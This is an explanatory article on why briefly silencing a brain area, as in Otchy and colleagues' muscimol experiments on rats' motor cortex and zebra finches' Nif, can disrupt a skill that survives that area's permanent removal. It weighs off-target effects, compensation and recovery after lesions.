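# Why silencing a brain area for minutes can abolish a behaviour that survives its permanent removal

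## Two ways of removing a brain area, and why they can disagree

Neuroscientists learn what a brain area does largely by disabling it and observing what the animal can no longer do. An acute inactivation switches off the area's neurons suddenly and reversibly, for milliseconds to hours, and researchers test the animal while the area is silent. A chronic lesion destroys the area permanently, and researchers test the animal days or weeks later. In several well-studied cases, acute inactivation ruins a learned behaviour but a chronic lesion leaves it intact, even though one would expect both to impair the behaviour if the area matters for it.

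A single rat can show both results. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice for water, with a fixed pause between presses, usually 700 milliseconds. With practice, each rat settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers then injected one rat, Kansas, with 100 nanolitres of a weak solution of muscimol, a drug that silences neurons near the injection site for hours by activating their inhibitory GABA-A receptors. They injected it into the forelimb area of motor cortex, on the side of the brain opposite the paw Kansas mainly used. An hour and a half later, Kansas still went to the lever and attempted the task, but its paw movements had lost their usual shape and its performance had dropped. The researchers later destroyed the rat's motor cortex and gave it no practice for ten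 days. In its first session back, it performed as it had before the operation.

The result is odder because the temporary loss was also the smaller one. The lesions in this line of work removed more than 23 cubic millimetres of cortex. In earlier experiments, ten times as much muscimol affected roughly 4 to 14 cubic millimetres, so the droplet in Kansas must have silenced only a fraction of what the lesion later removed. The same paper reports a similar reversal in zebra finches, whose song is disrupted by muscimol in a song nucleus, Nif, yet sounds normal two days after that nucleus is removed. Similar mismatches occur in other brain areas, and the acute effect is almost always more severe.

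### The inference that both methods serve

Recording from neurons cannot by itself show what an area contributes, because neurons may be active during a behaviour that does not depend on them. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) note in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that recordings suggest auditory cortex is involved in nearly every hearing task, while silencing experiments give widely varying results. To move from correlation to cause, researchers remove an area and attribute to it whatever ability is lost.

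*Methods matter*, a primer on these techniques (Bell and Bultitude, 2018), describes how researchers strengthen the argument. If damage to an area impairs one ability but spares another, this dissociation makes a general cause such as drowsiness less likely. A double dissociation is stronger evidence. In that case, damage to a different area impairs the second ability but spares the first, so it is hard to argue that one task was simply more difficult than the other.

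Even a double dissociation depends on the often unstated assumption that the rest of the brain keeps working as before. Neither method guarantees this. Acute inactivation gives the rest of the brain almost no time to adjust, so a behaviour may fail because another area has suddenly lost its usual input. Bell and Bultitude acknowledge that any lost function may depend either on the silenced area or on another area that it normally feeds. After a chronic lesion, the rest of the brain has plenty of time to change, and an animal that passes the test may be solving the task with a reorganised brain. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, point out that such experiments are hardest to interpret when a function is spread over a large network, as is probably the case for most of the behaviours discussed here.

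The two methods also test slightly different things. Slonina and colleagues argue that temporary silencing gives a clearer view of what an area normally takes part in, as distinct from what it is strictly needed for, which is what a lesion tests. Bray, Clarke and colleagues (2024) write in *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning* that if a behaviour comes back after an area is permanently destroyed, the area may have had a causal part in controlling it at the time, but the dead neurons were not themselves necessary. On that reading, the Kansas results need not contradict each other. It is harder to say whether "had a causal part" means that motor cortex was contributing to the behaviour, or only that silencing it suddenly disrupted the behaviour.

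### Lesions by suction, toxin and current

Lesions are the older tool. Jean Pierre Flourens was removing brain tissue from animals in the 1820s. Bence Ölveczky, who supervised the work on Kansas, told Williams in *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that most of what was known about brain function before the reversible techniques came from "more than a century of lesion studies".

In a suction lesion, the surgeon opens the skull and removes the tissue by eye. This can clear a large area completely, but it also tends to cut fibres of passage, which are nerve fibres that run through the area on their way between other regions. A toxin lesion can avoid this by using a substance such as ibotenic acid, which overexcites neurons until they die but spares the fibres passing between them. However, it is hard to tell exactly how far the injected toxin has spread. The difference between the methods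 has changed conclusions about the monkey's orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. Researchers long thought this area was responsible for relearning which object brings a reward, but toxin lesions that spared the fibres left this ability largely intact, as Bell and Bultitude recount.

An electric current can also kill tissue through a previously implanted electrode. Bray and colleagues built a device that passes current between two neighbouring contacts of an implanted recording array, and used it on awake monkeys, which showed no signs of pain or stress. The lesion needs no surgery or sedation that day, so the experimenter can record from the surviving neurons and test the animal almost at once.

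Any permanent lesion can also cause damage beyond the area removed. Neurons that were connected to the lost tissue may degenerate over the following days and weeks, and damage to blood vessels can extend the injury. Researchers may therefore overestimate the area's role when a deficit lasts, just as they may underestimate it when the behaviour recovers.

### Muscimol, cooling and light

Muscimol can reach almost any depth in the brain and spares fibres of passage. Because it wears off, an experimenter can alternate sessions of muscimol and harmless salt solution in the same animal. As with the toxins, its spread is difficult to check.

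To cool an area of cortex, a surgeon places a small metal loop against its surface and the experimenter pumps chilled liquid through the loop. In the monkey experiments of *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* (2026), the loop stayed near 5 °C for 30 to 60 minutes at a time. *Macaque anterior cingulate cortex deactivation impairs performance and alters lateral prefrontal oscillatory activities in a rule-switching task* (2019) reports that cortex stops responding below 20 °C and responds normally again above 24 °C. It also reports that tissue temperature rises by 10 to 20 °C for every millimetre away from the loop, so a half-millimetre gap between the loop and the brain can change how much cortex is silenced. Cooling suits large areas near the surface but reaches deep structures poorly.

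Optogenetics uses a virus or selective breeding to give neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that light can excite or silence them. Light can silence excitatory neurons directly, or it can drive local inhibitory neurons that shut them down. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how well this works in mouse cortex in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*. Modest light that drove inhibitory neurons reduced the firing of excitatory neurons by more than 80% near the centre of the beam. But the silencing spread a millimetre or more sideways, well beyond the light, because neighbouring neurons had lost the input that kept them active. When the light went off, firing rose above its normal level, by more than 30% after four seconds of even fairly weak light.

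The tools differ enormously in speed.

| Tool | Time to take effect | Time until the area works again | Earliest useful test of behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light driving inhibitory neurons | Detectable at about 4 milliseconds, full at about 18 | Firing resumes when the light ends, but overshoots for hundreds of milliseconds | Within the same trial | Li and colleagues |
| Cooling loop | 5–10 minutes | About 2 minutes | Once the loop is cold | *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* |
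| Muscimol | 10–20 minutes | A few hours, with traces for up to a day | Within 20 minutes in awake finches; 1.5 hours in the rats, which had a light anaesthetic for the injection | Bell and Bultitude; Otchy and colleagues |
| Current through an implanted electrode | Under a minute of current | Never | Minutes in monkeys; finches sang again after 1.3 hours on average | Bray and colleagues; Otchy and colleagues |
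| Suction or toxin | During or soon after surgery | Never | A few days to a few weeks | Bell and Bultitude |

### The days that surgery hides

After a suction or toxin lesion, the animal is recovering from surgery and for a while does very little that an experimenter could score. Finches do not sing for a day or two after such an operation, and the rats in the lever-pressing work had their first test five to ten days after theirs. If losing the area had disrupted the behaviour for only 24 hours, the usual lesion experiment would have recorded no deficit.

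Studies of human patients also miss the period just after the brain damage, and the gap is often longer. In the first days after a stroke or an accident, patients may be drowsy, have other injuries or want to spend time with their families, so researchers typically meet them days, weeks or even years later.

The ordinary comparison between silencing and lesions therefore mixes up two differences. Silencing is reversible and a lesion is permanent, but the experimenter also tests the animal within minutes or hours of silencing and days after a lesion. Kansas under muscimol and Kansas ten days after surgery differ in both respects. To separate them, the experimenter has to watch an animal in the first hours after a permanent lesion. This can be done by passing current through an electrode already in place, as Otchy and colleagues did in finches. Poor performance straight after any procedure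 may still come from the procedure itself, and only a comparison with animals that had similar damage elsewhere can rule this out.

### The terms of the dispute

A downstream circuit is one that receives signals, directly or indirectly, from the area that the experimenter manipulates. The rat's motor cortex sends signals to the basal ganglia, the brainstem and the spinal cord, among other places. If one of these circuits could do its job without any information from motor cortex, but fails when its accustomed input suddenly stops, that failure is an off-target effect. Slonina and colleagues also use the phrase for drugs or cold that spread into neighbouring tissue, which is a separate problem, addressed by a smaller dose or a control injection in that tissue. The kind of off-target effect that matters for Kansas can occur even when the drug stays where the experimenter put it.

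Two processes could restore a behaviour after a lesion. In compensation, another circuit takes over what the lost area used to do, perhaps by using a new strategy. In homeostatic regulation, neurons slowly adjust their own excitability or inputs until their activity returns to its usual level. This may simply restore a circuit that was already producing the behaviour before the lesion.

Otchy and colleagues took two more terms from genetics. An area has a permissive role if a behaviour requires its activity but that activity supplies no information the behaviour needs. It has an instructive role if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour uses. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) illustrate the permissive role with an area that provides a steady background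 of excitation or inhibition, which sets how sensitive a downstream region is.

Suddenly silencing an area stops the behaviour whether the area's role is permissive or instructive, so the role cannot be inferred from an acute deficit. Recovery after a lesion is also ambiguous, because the downstream circuit may have readjusted to the loss of a permissive input, or another area may have replaced an instructive one. Quintana and colleagues conclude that it is hard to determine which has happened using the standard methods, even in combination.

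There are three possible explanations for cases like that of Kansas. Otchy and colleagues propose that sudden silencing disables downstream circuits that can run the behaviour by themselves, and that these circuits regain their balance in the days after a lesion. A rival explanation is that the area does contribute to the behaviour in the intact animal, and spare circuits take over once it is permanently gone. A third is that an area's role depends on the task and on how the animal learned it, so the same area can be essential to one skill and dispensable for a similar-looking one.

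## Rats trained to press a lever twice

Kansas and the other rats in these experiments learned the two-press task in their home cages, where a computer ran three one-hour sessions a day, seven days a week. *The Role of the Basal Ganglia in Executing and Learning Complex Motor Sequences* (Ko, 2016) describes the training. Untrained rats tend to press again after about 300 milliseconds, so they have to learn to delay the second press. At first the computer rewarded any gap between 200 and 1,100 milliseconds. It then narrowed the range as the rat improved and widened it when the rat did badly, so that roughly a third of attempts always earned water. Gaps closer to 700 milliseconds earned more. After a failed attempt, the rat had to leave the lever alone for 1.2 seconds.

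Most rats needed 10,000 to 15,000 attempts over several weeks to learn the task. By then each had its own routine for filling the gap between presses. Some scratched the wall, and one made a movement like a DJ spinning a record, according to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit*. Ölveczky assumed that the rats did not know they were timing anything and had found a series of movements that produced a large drop of water. A trained rat repeated its routine almost identically from one attempt to the next, while different rats moved quite differently. The paw's path is therefore a more sensitive measure than timing alone, because it would show that a rat with brain damage had found a new way to wait 700 milliseconds even if its success rate looked normal.

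The task also avoids two problems that had confused earlier work on motor cortex. The first is that many mammals need motor cortex for fine control of the paws and digits, so a lesion will ruin any skill that requires such control, wherever the brain stores the learned sequence. Pressing this lever takes very little force and no fine grip. *The role of motor cortex in the acquisition and production of learned motor sequences* (Kawai, 2014) reports that motor cortex lesions did impair rats trained to make spatially precise movements with a joystick.

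The other problem is accidental practice. An animal that has trouble walking or seeing after a lesion practises all day, so an experimenter cannot easily tell whether it recovered without practice or relearned the skill. A rat has no reason to press anything twice, 700 milliseconds apart, outside the training sessions. Otchy and colleagues chose the task partly because they could prevent practice by not running it.

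### Lesions before and after learning

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, used this task to test whether a trained rat still needs its motor cortex. They first gave each rat a ten-day break with its brain intact, to see how much the lack of practice alone affected it. They then used a toxin to destroy motor cortex on the side opposite the paw that made the first press. After testing the rat again, they destroyed motor cortex on the other side. The lesions included the primary and secondary motor areas.

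On its first day back after a lesion, a typical rat performed the same routine as before. Ölveczky (2015) reported in an October lecture, *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*, that the lesions had a significant effect in only one of 11 rats. Ko, who took part in the study, compared one rat's average paw paths before and after the break, and before and after each of the two lesions, using only attempts with gaps of 680 to 735 milliseconds between presses. Neither lesion impaired the movement. The second lesion also addresses the possibility that motor cortex on the undamaged side had taken over after the first.

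Kawai and colleagues then destroyed motor cortex in another 11 rats before any training. These rats pressed the lever normally at first, but their timing remained erratic and they never mastered the task, even though some trained for months. Intact rats needed about 15,000 attempts on average, while Ko shows a lesioned rat still missing the target after 30,000. Ölveczky thinks motor cortex acts as a "tutor" for older circuits beneath the cortex, which can run the finished routine on their own.

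This failure to learn also helps explain why the trained rats succeeded. Rats without motor cortex could not learn the skill in months of practice, so a trained rat that performs it on its first day back after the lesion has not relearned it from scratch. The circuits that produced the movement after the lesion must already have held most of what they needed. However, Kawai found that rats lesioned after some exposure to the task could still learn to adjust the timing of their presses. The experiments also leave open whether motor cortex had been helping to produce the movement before the lesion.

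### Silencing motor cortex for a few hours

Otchy and colleagues tested sudden silencing in five trained rats. They first opened a small hole in the skull over the forelimb area and fitted a removable cap. The rats then recovered for ten days and trained for at least another week, so any lasting effect of the surgery would already have appeared in their baseline performance.

On injection days, each rat received 100 nanolitres of muscimol, injected 1.5 millimetres deep under a light anaesthetic, as already described for Kansas. The procedure took 15 to 30 minutes, and the rat was behaving normally a few minutes later. The test session lasted only ten minutes, which gave the rat little time to adapt. On alternate experimental days, the rat went through the same procedure with harmless salt solution.

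The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the gap between presses was within 20% of the target, or 560 to 840 milliseconds for a rat trained on 700. Muscimol sharply reduced the success rate and disrupted the paw movements. A difference this large from salt solution would rarely arise by chance (P = 0.0002). Salt solution had no detectable effect compared with baseline (P = 0.99), so neither the anaesthetic nor the injection can explain the deficit.

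The experiment used only five rats, with one to three sessions per rat in each condition. The researchers knew which substance each rat had received, but this matters less than it would if a person had judged the movements, because the success rate was based on automatically recorded lever presses.

The usual concentration was 25 millimolar. When the researchers gave two rats larger volumes, 200 and 400 nanolitres, the animals made only a few single presses and earned no rewards. The researchers wanted a dose that left the rats trying, because they could learn little about whether a rat still had the skill if it had given up on the task.

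The usual dose of muscimol was too strong for Kansas, leaving the rat with very few successful attempts, so the researchers diluted the drug to 1 millimolar, a twenty-fifth of the usual concentration. Kansas then pressed the lever readily but still performed badly. Kansas kept the skill after the later lesion, despite having been especially sensitive to muscimol.

Kansas is the only animal for which Otchy and colleagues report both results. They also compared the five muscimol rats with the lesioned rats of Kawai and colleagues, using sessions from the second week of training after the lesion. The lesioned rats therefore had extra time and practice, but this is not a serious weakness, because Kawai and colleagues saw the old movements return on the first day of training, as happened with Kansas.

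### How far the drug spread

If muscimol leaked from motor cortex into a deeper area that the skill depends on, the rats would fail for a reason unrelated to motor cortex. Otchy and colleagues had no direct measurement of where the muscimol spread in their rats, so they relied on earlier studies of larger injections, in which the drug affected at most about 14 cubic millimetres, compared with more than 23 for the lesions.

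The margin is smaller when measured by the amount of drug instead of the volume of liquid. The earlier injections contained 2 and 9 nanomoles of muscimol, and the usual dose in the rats contained 2.5. It is therefore safer to assume that the usual dose could have affected as much tissue as the earlier injections, not a tenth as much. Even then, the affected area would be well below the size of the lesions. Kansas received only 0.1 nanomoles in the diluted injection, a twentieth of the smaller earlier dose.

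The researchers also injected 100 nanolitres of a fluorescent dye into one rat and examined its brain an hour and a half later, the same delay as in the behavioural tests. The dye had spread through a much smaller area than the lesions covered. This is indirect evidence of how far muscimol spreads, since the dye is a different molecule and may spread differently.

Volume is an imperfect measure, because even a small patch of silenced tissue could lie partly outside the area that the lesions removed. The researchers tested for this in the finches by injecting muscimol into neighbouring tissue, but they did not do so in the rats. The best available evidence is the result from Kansas. Diluting the drug 25-fold should have greatly reduced any leak into a deeper area, yet the rat's performance remained poor. A leak is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the rat experiments do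 not exclude it.

### Exciting motor cortex with light

Otchy and colleagues disrupted motor cortex in five other rats with light instead of a drug. Before training, they injected a virus that gave some motor cortex neurons the gene for Chrimson, a protein that makes neurons fire under red light. Once the rats had mastered the task, the researchers mounted a small battery-powered lamp over motor cortex on the side opposite the working paw. An infrared signal switched it on, so the rat could move without a cable.

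The lamp came on at the first lever press in about 30% of attempts and stayed on for either one second or 50 milliseconds. Neither pulse produced visible movement in a resting rat. During the task, both reduced the success rate, the one-second pulse in five rats (P = 0.00003) and the 50-millisecond pulse in the three rats that received it (P = 0.01). The longer pulse reduced it more.

Unlike the muscimol experiment, this one compared attempts with and without light from the same session, often seconds apart, so a rat's general health or motivation could hardly explain the difference. Even the short pulse, which came at the start and ended long before the second press was due, was enough to spoil a movement lasting most of a second.

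Unlike removing motor cortex, exciting it with light makes many of its neurons fire together in a way that they presumably never do in an ordinary attempt. Such a burst could disrupt a downstream circuit that needs no input from motor cortex, much as a loud noise can make a pianist stumble. The result therefore shows that motor cortex can interfere with the circuits that produce the skill, but not that those circuits normally rely on it for information.

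### What the rat experiments did not measure

Otchy and colleagues proposed that silencing motor cortex disrupts downstream circuits, but in the rats they inferred this from behaviour alone. They did not record from the basal ganglia, the brainstem or any other downstream area while motor cortex was silent. At the time, nobody had worked out which circuits produced this skill, so it was not clear where to record.

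They also did not test any rat in the first days after a lesion, so although the rat results fit the proposal, they lack the observation that could most easily have contradicted it. The proposal implies that a rat tested within hours of losing its motor cortex should fail, much as Kansas did under muscimol, and then improve without practice. Normal performance that early would count against the proposal, because the loss would have been just as sudden as under muscimol and the downstream circuits would have had no time to recover.

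### The circuits that the learned skill needs

Later experiments narrowed down which regions beneath the cortex the skill depends on. The striatum is the main input structure of the basal ganglia. When Ko destroyed its outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, in trained rats, their performance collapsed. Lesions of the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum had little effect. The dorsolateral striatum receives signals from both motor cortex and the thalamus, a group of relay nuclei deep in the brain, so the skill might depend on input from either.

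Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, used two viruses to silence these inputs separately. They injected one into the dorsolateral striatum, where it entered the ends of incoming nerve fibres and carried a genetic switch back to the cells they came from. They injected the other into either motor cortex or the thalamus. It carried the gene for part of tetanus toxin, but only cells with the switch could use the gene. The toxin stops a neuron from releasing its chemical signals, so the cell stays alive but can no longer influence its targets.

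The table sets these results beside those of the lesion experiments.

| Part removed or silenced | Before training | After training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | Rats never mastered the task | Skill intact at the first test | Kawai and colleagues |
| Motor cortex neurons projecting to the dorsolateral striatum | Rats never mastered the task | Skill intact | Wolff and colleagues |
| Thalamic neurons projecting to the dorsolateral striatum | No experiment | Skill lost, with no recovery after long retraining | Wolff and colleagues |
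| Dorsolateral striatum | Rats never mastered the task | Skill lost | Wolff and colleagues; Ko |
| Dorsomedial striatum | Slow start, then normal mastery | Skill largely intact | Wolff and colleagues; Ko |

The rats with silenced thalamic neurons kept pressing the lever for water, but they lost their individual routines. Their movements became simple, repetitive presses that were similar across rats and resembled those of beginners. They also no longer distinguished between the short wait within an attempt and the longer wait after a failed one.

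A further experiment suggests that at least part of the memory lies in the dorsolateral striatum. Wolff and colleagues injected trained rats with ZIP, a substance that reverses the strengthening of excitatory connections between neurons. Injections into motor cortex had no more effect than surgery and a break from training, but rats injected in the dorsolateral striatum fell to roughly the level of beginners and needed about 25,000 attempts to relearn the task. That they could relearn it indicates that the injection had not destroyed the circuit, although researchers are still studying how ZIP works.

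The viral method silenced only about half of the motor cortex neurons it targeted, but that was enough to prevent untrained rats from learning. This makes it less likely that trained rats kept their skill just because enough neurons remained active. A bigger uncertainty is that the silenced neurons, in both the motor cortex and the thalamus, also have branches to brain areas outside the striatum, and some of the effects may come from those branches.

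These results make it harder to argue that the skill survives because rat brains are generally good at recovering. The loss of thalamic input was also permanent, but those rats did not recover even with extensive practice. If spare circuits can take over from motor cortex, they must be able to replace its contribution in particular.

The experiments also suggest that sudden silencing of motor cortex might disrupt the skill through its effect on the dorsolateral striatum. In a trained rat, this area still receives signals from motor cortex, although it can support the skill without them. Cutting off those signals abruptly could disturb its response to the thalamic input that it does need. Wolff and colleagues did not test this. Their toxin silenced neurons permanently, and the rats had five days to recover from surgery before they returned to the lever, so the experiment resembles a chronic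 lesion more than an injection of muscimol.

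## Zebra finches silenced in Nif

Nobody knew which downstream circuit to record from in the rats, but researchers had already mapped the brain areas that control song in zebra finches. Pilot experiments in songbirds had prompted the whole study by Otchy and colleagues.

A male zebra finch learns one song from its father and as an adult sings it thousands of times a day, according to UT Southwestern's *Birds' songs may help unlock brain patterns behind speech* (2026). The core of the song is a motif, a fixed sequence of a few separate sounds called syllables. The bird usually repeats the motif several times in a row. Like the rats' lever-pressing routines, the song is precise and differs from one animal to the next. A bird can practise it only by singing, so it gets no accidental practice from other activities.

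### The song circuit

HVC sets the timing of song. Its output neurons fire in a fixed sequence, which they pass to another nucleus, RA, which controls the motor neurons of the vocal organ. An adult bird that loses HVC on both sides can no longer sing its learned song. It instead produces something like subsong, the variable, unstructured babbling of a young bird just beginning to learn.

Nif is one of several areas that send excitatory signals to HVC. It is tiny, about 0.035 cubic millimetres, and lies among the brain's auditory areas. When a finch sleeps, its HVC neurons normally fire bursts that resemble their activity during song. In *Sleep-Related Spike Bursts in HVC Are Driven by the Nucleus Interface*, Hahnloser and Fee (2006) injected muscimol into Nif in sleeping finches, and the bursts temporarily disappeared. They also recorded from both nuclei at once and found that Nif neurons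 drove HVC strongly.

Even so, birds can still sing their song after Nif is destroyed, as Cardin and colleagues (2005) showed in *Sensorimotor nucleus NIf is necessary for auditory processing but not vocal motor output*. Their lesions did stop HVC neurons from responding selectively to recordings of the bird's own song. HVC therefore uses input from Nif when the bird listens, but apparently doesn't need it for singing.

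### Destroying Nif with a toxin

Otchy and colleagues began by repeating this lesion, injecting the toxin NMA into Nif on both sides of the brain. They report on five birds whose brains they later examined, confirming that the toxin had destroyed all of Nif.

The birds did not sing on the first day after surgery. On the second day they sang again, and their songs were close to normal. The researchers measured each syllable's duration and its Wiener entropy, which is high for a hiss and low for a pure tone. Together these values form a distribution that is characteristic of each bird. The researchers calculated how far this distribution had shifted since the operation and compared that with the ordinary shift between two consecutive days before surgery. They found no significant change on day 2, 3 or 7 (P = 0.14).

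The birds had not sung since the operation, so they could not have relearned the song by practising it. However, a test on only five birds could miss a small change, and a different measurement later revealed one.

### Silencing Nif with muscimol

To test sudden silencing, the researchers needed birds that would sing soon after being injected without an anaesthetic. For 10 to 14 days, they put each bird in a foam restraint with its head fixed for about ten minutes every morning, until it reliably sang within half an hour of being restrained. They then injected 27 nanolitres of muscimol into Nif on both sides of the brain in five awake birds.

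The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their learned song had degraded into something like subsong. Their syllables changed far more than after an injection of salt solution (P = 0.00001). Six to eight hours after the silencing injection, their songs no longer differed detectably from those sung after salt solution.

Otchy and colleagues also compared the syllable lengths with those in another research group's recordings of five adult birds without HVC, and found no significant difference (P = 0.24). With Nif silent, birds that still had an HVC sang much like birds without one, which suggests that HVC had stopped working properly. This is modest evidence on its own, because the comparison covers one feature of the song in two small groups, and failing to find a difference does not show that the songs are the same.

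In *A sensorimotor area in the songbird brain is required for production* (2016), researchers silenced Nif in younger birds, late juveniles that already sang a stereotyped song. These birds also fell back to something like subsong, even when Nif was silenced on only one side. When the researchers silenced both Nif and LMAN, the output nucleus of the basal ganglia circuit that drives subsong, the birds stopped singing. The subsong-like singing that remains when Nif is silent seems to come from the basal ganglia circuit, and HVC seems to contribute too little to produce song by itself.

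The effect of permanent lesions was temporary in this study too, with song recovering within a day. Its conclusion, unlike that of Otchy and colleagues, is that Nif is a source of the drive that produces song, and that song recovers because the rest of the song system compensates. Both groups saw song collapse under muscimol and return after a lesion, so this pattern alone isn't enough to determine what Nif normally does.

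### Could the drug have reached HVC?

HVC is near Nif, so muscimol might have leaked into HVC and silenced it directly. That would produce the same babbling the researchers heard, even if silencing Nif had no effect.

The researchers tested whether muscimol was leaking from Nif into HVC by injecting the same dose into the same five birds, 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif and closer to HVC. The song did not change, although a leak should have disrupted it at least as much from there. In two birds they also injected 9 nanolitres into Nif, a third of the usual volume, and the song broke down just as badly. One of these birds' songs was already severely degraded three minutes after the smaller injection, which leaves little time for the drug to travel. The researchers also mixed a fluorescent dye into each bird's last injection and confirmed that every injection site lay inside Nif. These checks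 make a leak much less plausible here than in the rats.

In an earlier study, *Regulation of learned vocal behavior by an auditory motor cortical nucleus*, Naie and Hahnloser (2011) tried to silence Nif in adult finches but saw no obvious effect on song structure. Otchy and colleagues consider this finding tentative, because it is uncertain how much drug the adult birds received and because experiments in juveniles gave conflicting results. They add that every one of their own injections into Nif severely degraded the song.

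Otchy and colleagues' result is probably the more reliable of the two. An injection that is too small or misses its target will leave the song intact, but given the controls, the degraded songs are hard to explain unless silencing Nif caused them. However, they did not repeat the earlier procedure to find out why it had not degraded the song, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

### Recording from HVC while Nif is destroyed

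The researchers designed the next experiment to observe the period that surgery normally hides. In 11 birds, they implanted an electrode in or beside the right Nif and a set of recording electrodes in the right HVC. All the birds were singing normally within a week. The researchers then waited until a bird was singing and passed 50 microamps through the Nif electrode for 30 to 40 seconds. The bird stopped singing at once, while the recording continued.

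Some electrodes missed their target, and the damage ranged from none of Nif to all of it. The current destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four birds, and the main results come from these birds.

In the four birds, HVC activity dropped sharply as soon as Nif was gone, even when the birds were silent. This background activity then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours, meaning that about 63% of the loss was restored in that time. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average. If the recovery followed a simple exponential curve, HVC had regained only about a third of its lost activity by then.

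Some of the first songs were severely degraded and did not resemble the bird's old song. Others broke off partway through the motif. Overall, the disruption was milder than under muscimol. The researchers plausibly attribute this to the intact Nif and HVC on the other side of the brain, but silencing one side in the juveniles was enough to reduce their song to babbling, so the birds' age or the method may also matter.

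The researchers aligned HVC activity with the syllables of each song, stretching or compressing each recording slightly to fit a common template. In the hours after the lesion, the activity pattern was similar from one song to the next but strikingly different from the pattern before the lesion. The old pattern returned over the next few days. The researchers compared these changes with the small ones that appear in any long recording, which they had measured in three of the same birds before the lesion.

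The different measures recovered at different speeds.

| Measure in the four birds | After the lesion | When it no longer differed significantly from normal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of motifs that the bird completed | Lower | Day 1 |
| Duration and noisiness of syllables | Disrupted | Day 2 |
| Pattern of HVC activity during song | Strikingly different | Start of day 3 |
| Strength of HVC activity during song | Lower | End of day 3 |
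| Tempo of the motif | Slower | After day 4 |

These times are approximate, because with only four birds a small remaining difference could easily go undetected. The neural measurements probably understate how badly HVC was working at first, because the researchers could line up HVC activity only with songs they could still recognise, which excluded the worst ones.

The pattern of HVC activity moved back towards its old form mainly overnight (P = 0.01), while the strength of the activity increased during the day (P = 0.007). The daytime change in the pattern only just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.053), so this split is not clear-cut. Still, much of the pattern returned between the last song of one day and the first song of the next, when the birds were not singing.

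### Was it the loss of Nif or the current?

Passing a current through the brain could disturb HVC even without damaging Nif. The birds whose electrodes had missed were a useful comparison, because they had received the same current but kept much or all of their Nif.

Across all 11 birds, the more of Nif had been destroyed, the less HVC activity during song resembled its earlier pattern (correlation of −0.91) and the weaker that activity was (−0.87). A general effect of the current should have appeared in every bird, wherever the electrode was.

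A lesion that removes more of Nif may also cut more fibres of passage. Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to electrical lesions elsewhere in the song system in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*. The muscimol experiment helps to answer it, since muscimol spares such fibres and disrupted the song more severely than the lesions did.

### A song that stays slower

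After permanent Nif lesions, the birds sang more slowly for days, although Otchy and colleagues describe the lesions as having no noticeable effect once the birds sing again. They measured tempo each day, about an hour after the lights came on, as the average length of 100 consecutive motifs. In birds that had lost Nif on both sides, the slowing was still significant on day 7, the last day reported. In birds that had lost it on one side, the slowing lasted for the first four days.

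According to the paper's text, the song slowed "only to recover in the ensuing days". This fits the birds with one-sided lesions, but the statistics do not show a full recovery in the others. Their tempo may have still been returning to normal, or it may have settled at a slightly slower rate. In *The Song Must Go On*, researchers cut through HVC itself on both sides, and the song also became slightly longer and more variable, but most of that change disappeared within days.

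HVC controls the timing of song, so the slowing suggests that Nif normally contributes something to HVC's activity. That contribution could be steady excitation rather than information about which syllable comes next. The excitation could bring each group of HVC neurons to its firing threshold slightly sooner, which would speed up the whole sequence. Otchy and colleagues built a computer model of HVC that behaves this way. The lasting change in tempo is therefore compatible with a permissive role for Nif, but it also shows that a bird's song remains slightly different after Nif is removed.

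### Removing and exciting HVC's inputs

HVC also receives excitation from areas other than Nif, so another input might have taken Nif's place after the lesion. Trusel and colleagues tested the most obvious candidates. In six birds, they used toxins to destroy four areas on both sides of the brain: Nif, two other forebrain areas that excite HVC, and lMAN, the basal ganglia output that drives subsong. The lesions removed on average 93% of Nif, 83% of lMAN and all of the other two areas. The motif deteriorated temporarily, then returned to its earlier form. The birds also successfully started as many motifs as before.

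If one of these areas had replaced Nif, removing them together should have left a lasting deficit. The result does not rule out compensation within HVC or by its input from the thalamus, which the researchers left intact in these birds.

Trusel and colleagues also used light to excite Nif's nerve endings in HVC while four birds were singing. This kind of stimulation clearly increased HVC activity in anaesthetised birds, but during song neither a 200-millisecond pulse nor a one-second pulse changed the motif. If Nif's input controlled the song moment by moment, such crude stimulation should have disrupted it. This is some of the best evidence that the adult song does not depend on the details of Nif's input. In the rats, by contrast, exciting motor cortex with light impaired performance.

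Another of their experiments limits how far the Nif result generalises. When they used light to silence Uva, the thalamic nucleus that excites HVC, in the middle of a motif, the birds finished the motif but were less likely to begin another. HVC can therefore lose an input abruptly and still complete a sequence already under way. Whether a sudden loss disables HVC must depend on which input is lost and perhaps on how long the loss lasts, since the light silenced Uva for only a moment and muscimol acts for hours.

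### Why the finch experiments carry more weight

Otchy and colleagues recorded the downstream disturbance in the finches, whereas in the rats they had inferred it from the animals' failure at the lever. HVC activity changed as soon as Nif was destroyed, and it changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif. It returned to its earlier pattern over the same few days in which the song recovered. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin who was not involved in the work, told Williams that people could have suspected such distant effects, but that nobody had shown them "so explicitly".

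The finch experiments also show how the animal behaves in the first hours after a permanent lesion, which the rat experiments did not. After losing Nif, the birds sang badly when they first resumed singing, then improved over two days. If the difference between muscimol and lesions came only from the drug, they should have sung normally from the start. The deficit seems to follow from losing Nif suddenly, whether or not the loss is permanent.

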